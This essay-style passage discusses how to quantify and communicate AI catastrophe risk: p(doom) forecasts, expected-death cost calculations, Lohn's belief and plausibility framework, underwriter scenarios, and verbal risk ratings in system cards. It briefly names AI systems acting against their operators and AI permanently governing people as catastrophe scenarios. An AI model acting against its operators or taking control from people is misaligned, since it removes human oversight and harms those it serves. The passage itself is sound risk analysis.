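Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends the use of numbers. She worked for Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, so she had a professional interest in whether such numbers are useful. She argues that everyone makes claims about the future, and that people who avoid numbers use words that others misunderstand. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to common phrases, their answers for the same phrase varied widely.

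Numbers also allow people to check whether someone's beliefs fit together. One of Hickman's examples shows this, though perhaps not as she intended. An imagined sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. She also sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and after such an attack she would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These figures contradict each other, since the possibility of catastrophe after an attack already contributes

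$$0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.00001$$

which is ten times her total. If she stands by one in a million, she can't go above 1 in 10,000 after the attack. Nobody could have found this mistake if she had only said that catastrophe was very unlikely but that an attack would worry her.

Narayanan and Kapoor complained that a repeat of the tournament might produce different numbers. Hickman regards this as a strength, because forecasts ought to change with the evidence. Metaculus forecasters, for example, raised their estimates in the months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. They put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, when some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade.

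The example shows that a forecast can work as a gauge, at least for a war. But Hickman chose the example after the invasion, and people forecasting a war can draw on earlier wars and on visible evidence such as troops near a border. A p(doom) that rose from 10% to 20% over the same ten weeks might reflect real evidence of danger or a frightening week of news, and no event like the invasion would soon show which.

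The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Hickman thinks the exact spread of p(doom) estimates matters less than finding the warning signs of a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's progress on realistic tasks and its economic effects. Such forecasts can be checked within a few years, so readers can see who was right. People who have predicted AI's progress well deserve more attention when they make further forecasts about it, though predicting AI's capabilities is different from predicting whether people will keep control of it.

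### When a tenfold difference matters

The philosopher Huw Price defends the principle that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. This is a strong reply to people who dismiss a 1% chance of extinction because 1% sounds small. But the principle leaves open how much less likely the failure must be. Suppose a city ignores a danger to one person's life if the chance is below 1 in 1,000 a year. If that threshold fell in proportion to the number of people at risk, the city could ignore a danger to all 8 billion people only if the chance were below 1 in 8 trillion a year. No analysis can support a figure that low, because the chance of a mistake in the analysis is far greater. The city would then have to take seriously every imaginable way the world could end, a problem that Narayanan and Kapoor compare to Pascal's wager.

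Expected deaths can help us judge how much effort a danger deserves, instead of whether to ignore it. A 1% chance of 8 billion deaths means 80 million expected deaths, and a 10% chance means 800 million. Both numbers are enormous, so the difference matters only if some decision depends on it. If a society is willing to spend $1 million to save a life, a measure that reduces the risk by a hundredth of its size would justify spending up to $8 trillion if the risk is 10% (reducing it to 9.9%), but only $800 billion if the risk is 1%.

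| Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Expected deaths prevented | Most the measure is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 8 million | $8 trillion |
| 1% | 80 million | 800,000 | $800 billion |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 8,000 | $8 billion |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 80 | $80 million |

A $1 billion programme of safety research is worth the money whether the probability of catastrophe is 10%, 1% or even 0.01%. A restriction that costs the economy $3 trillion is worth it at 10% but not at 1%. The choice between 1% and 10% therefore matters for very expensive measures but hardly at all for cheap ones. A gauge that could only separate 1 in 100 from 1 in a million would still be enough to decide about the research, if it were reliable to that extent.

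The weak point of the calculation is the assumption that a measure would reduce the risk by a hundredth. People know even less about how much a measure would reduce the risk than about the risk itself. If a restriction made catastrophe more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor think it would, a higher p(doom) would be a reason against the restriction.

For some decisions the level of risk drops out altogether. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent 3 million deaths a year through better medicine, and a government considers delaying it by a year to make it safer. The delay saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than

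$$\frac{3 \text{ million}}{8 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.04$$

percentage points. This holds whether the chance starts at 1% or 10%. The government needs to know what the delay would achieve, and a survey of p(doom) does not tell it.

A low p(doom) may also be a poor reason for doing nothing. As a reader of Hanania's article pointed out, some optimists may be optimistic because they expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. Their estimates, unlike a thermometer reading, would then depend on how people are expected to respond to the risk. If a government used those estimates to justify leaving AI alone, it would remove the reason they were low.

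### Belief and plausibility

Some of the Nordic researchers declined to give a probability because they thought too little was known. Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University wants a way to report that lack of knowledge. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) asks how likely a six-sided die is to land on a star when only three of its sides have been seen, one with a star and two blank.

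One of the six sides certainly has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the degree of 1/6. Lohn calls this *belief*. Two sides certainly have no star, so up to four of the six could have one. He calls this 4/6 *plausibility*. The gap between belief and plausibility, 3/6, is ignorance. Someone who insisted on a single probability might answer 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. Someone else might give each hidden side an even chance of a star and answer 5/12. Both are guessing about the hidden sides, and the probability alone would not show that.

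To apply this to AI, an expert divides 100% between the evidence for catastrophe ($C$), the evidence against it ($N$) and what she does not know ($I$). Then

$$\text{belief} = C, \qquad \text{plausibility} = C + I, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{C}{C+N}$$

The last formula leaves out everything unknown and compares only the evidence on the two sides, as the answer of 1/3 does for the die. Lohn uses it to reexamine a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a group of concerned experts put it at 25%. In principle, both groups could see equally strong evidence for catastrophe.

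| | For | Against | Unknown | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned experts | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

On these invented figures, the groups disagree only about how much evidence there is that things will go well. Two groups who discovered this could stop arguing about disaster scenarios and examine the reasons to expect a good outcome. Lohn does not claim that the real groups thought this way, and their stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

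The questions are useful, but the arithmetic built on them is less reliable. Lohn combines the beliefs of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If both treat the remainder as unknown, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%. If both assign the remainder to no catastrophe, it is 3% under one standard rule and 4% under another. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and that experts who state belief and plausibility are still trying to quantify the unknowable. Plausibility also gives a minister with a limited budget little help in choosing between disasters that nobody understands, because all of them will have a plausibility close to 100%.

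### Scenarios for underwriters

*Dark Speculation*, a 2025 paper on AI risk analysis, starts from a different weakness: people can't assign probabilities to disasters they haven't imagined. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios explaining what causes each catastrophe and what might stop it. Insurance underwriters, who price possible losses, would then estimate each scenario's likelihood and damage, and decision-makers would combine the results.

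For example, the writers might describe AI agents that bring down a country's payment system for a week. If the underwriters put the probability at 1 in 200 a year and the losses at $40 billion, the expected loss is $200 million a year. The scenario, its probability and its losses together form what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk triplet. A government could ask how far a backup system would lower the probability or the losses, which it could hardly ask about a bare p(doom) of 10%.

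The paper recommends keeping the two groups independent, which is sensible because adding details to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely, and the people who wrote it are badly placed to notice this. Underwriters, however, know most about losses that resemble past ones, so their estimates would be more reliable for losses involving the payment system than for human extinction, for which there are no claims to study. The list of scenarios would also be incomplete, as it was for reactors.

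### Whose catastrophe

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raise the prior question of whose values determine what counts as an existential catastrophe. An influential definition includes any permanent loss of humanity's potential. They object that this assumes a particular picture of a good future, with very advanced technology and enormous numbers of people, which most of humanity has never been asked about and may not share. Under that view, a society that lived contentedly for a million years without expanding into space could count as a catastrophe. They want researchers to study how people might die out separately from debating which futures are worth having, and to involve many more people in that debate.

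The AI Impacts question leaves a similar choice to each respondent, who has to decide which kinds of disempowerment are as bad as extinction. Two researchers might both see a 2% chance of extinction and a 15% chance that AI systems will govern people kindly but permanently. If one finds that second future as bad as extinction and the other finds it acceptable, the first will answer 17% and the second 2%. Better forecasting would not close this gap, because their forecasts are already the same.

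### Ratings in words

People who distrust probability estimates can express their concern in words instead. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which many AI scientists signed, says that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and gives no probability. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the statement but prefer its bluntness to vague fears presented as precise figures. The statement expresses a priority well but doesn't show whether the risk is rising or falling.

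A developer's verbal ratings could in principle show whether risk is rising. Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on tests and risks, with each major model. In 2026 it rated the risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for its successor, Opus 5.5. These words alone don't establish that the risk rose, because the two ratings may not cover the same danger, users or safeguards. A system card can deal separately with the chance that a model helps someone make a weapon and the chance that it acts against its operators, and "very low" for one can't be compared with "low" for the other. Users and safeguards matter because the same model is more dangerous when anyone can use it without restrictions.

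Even if everything matched, the size of the step from "very low" to "low" would depend on what Anthropic meant by those words. Suppose "very low" means below 1 in 1,000 and "low" means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The risk might then have barely changed, from 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 900, or risen ten-thousandfold, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. If the company published the range behind each word and described the harm it meant, outsiders could at least tell which kind of step it was claiming.
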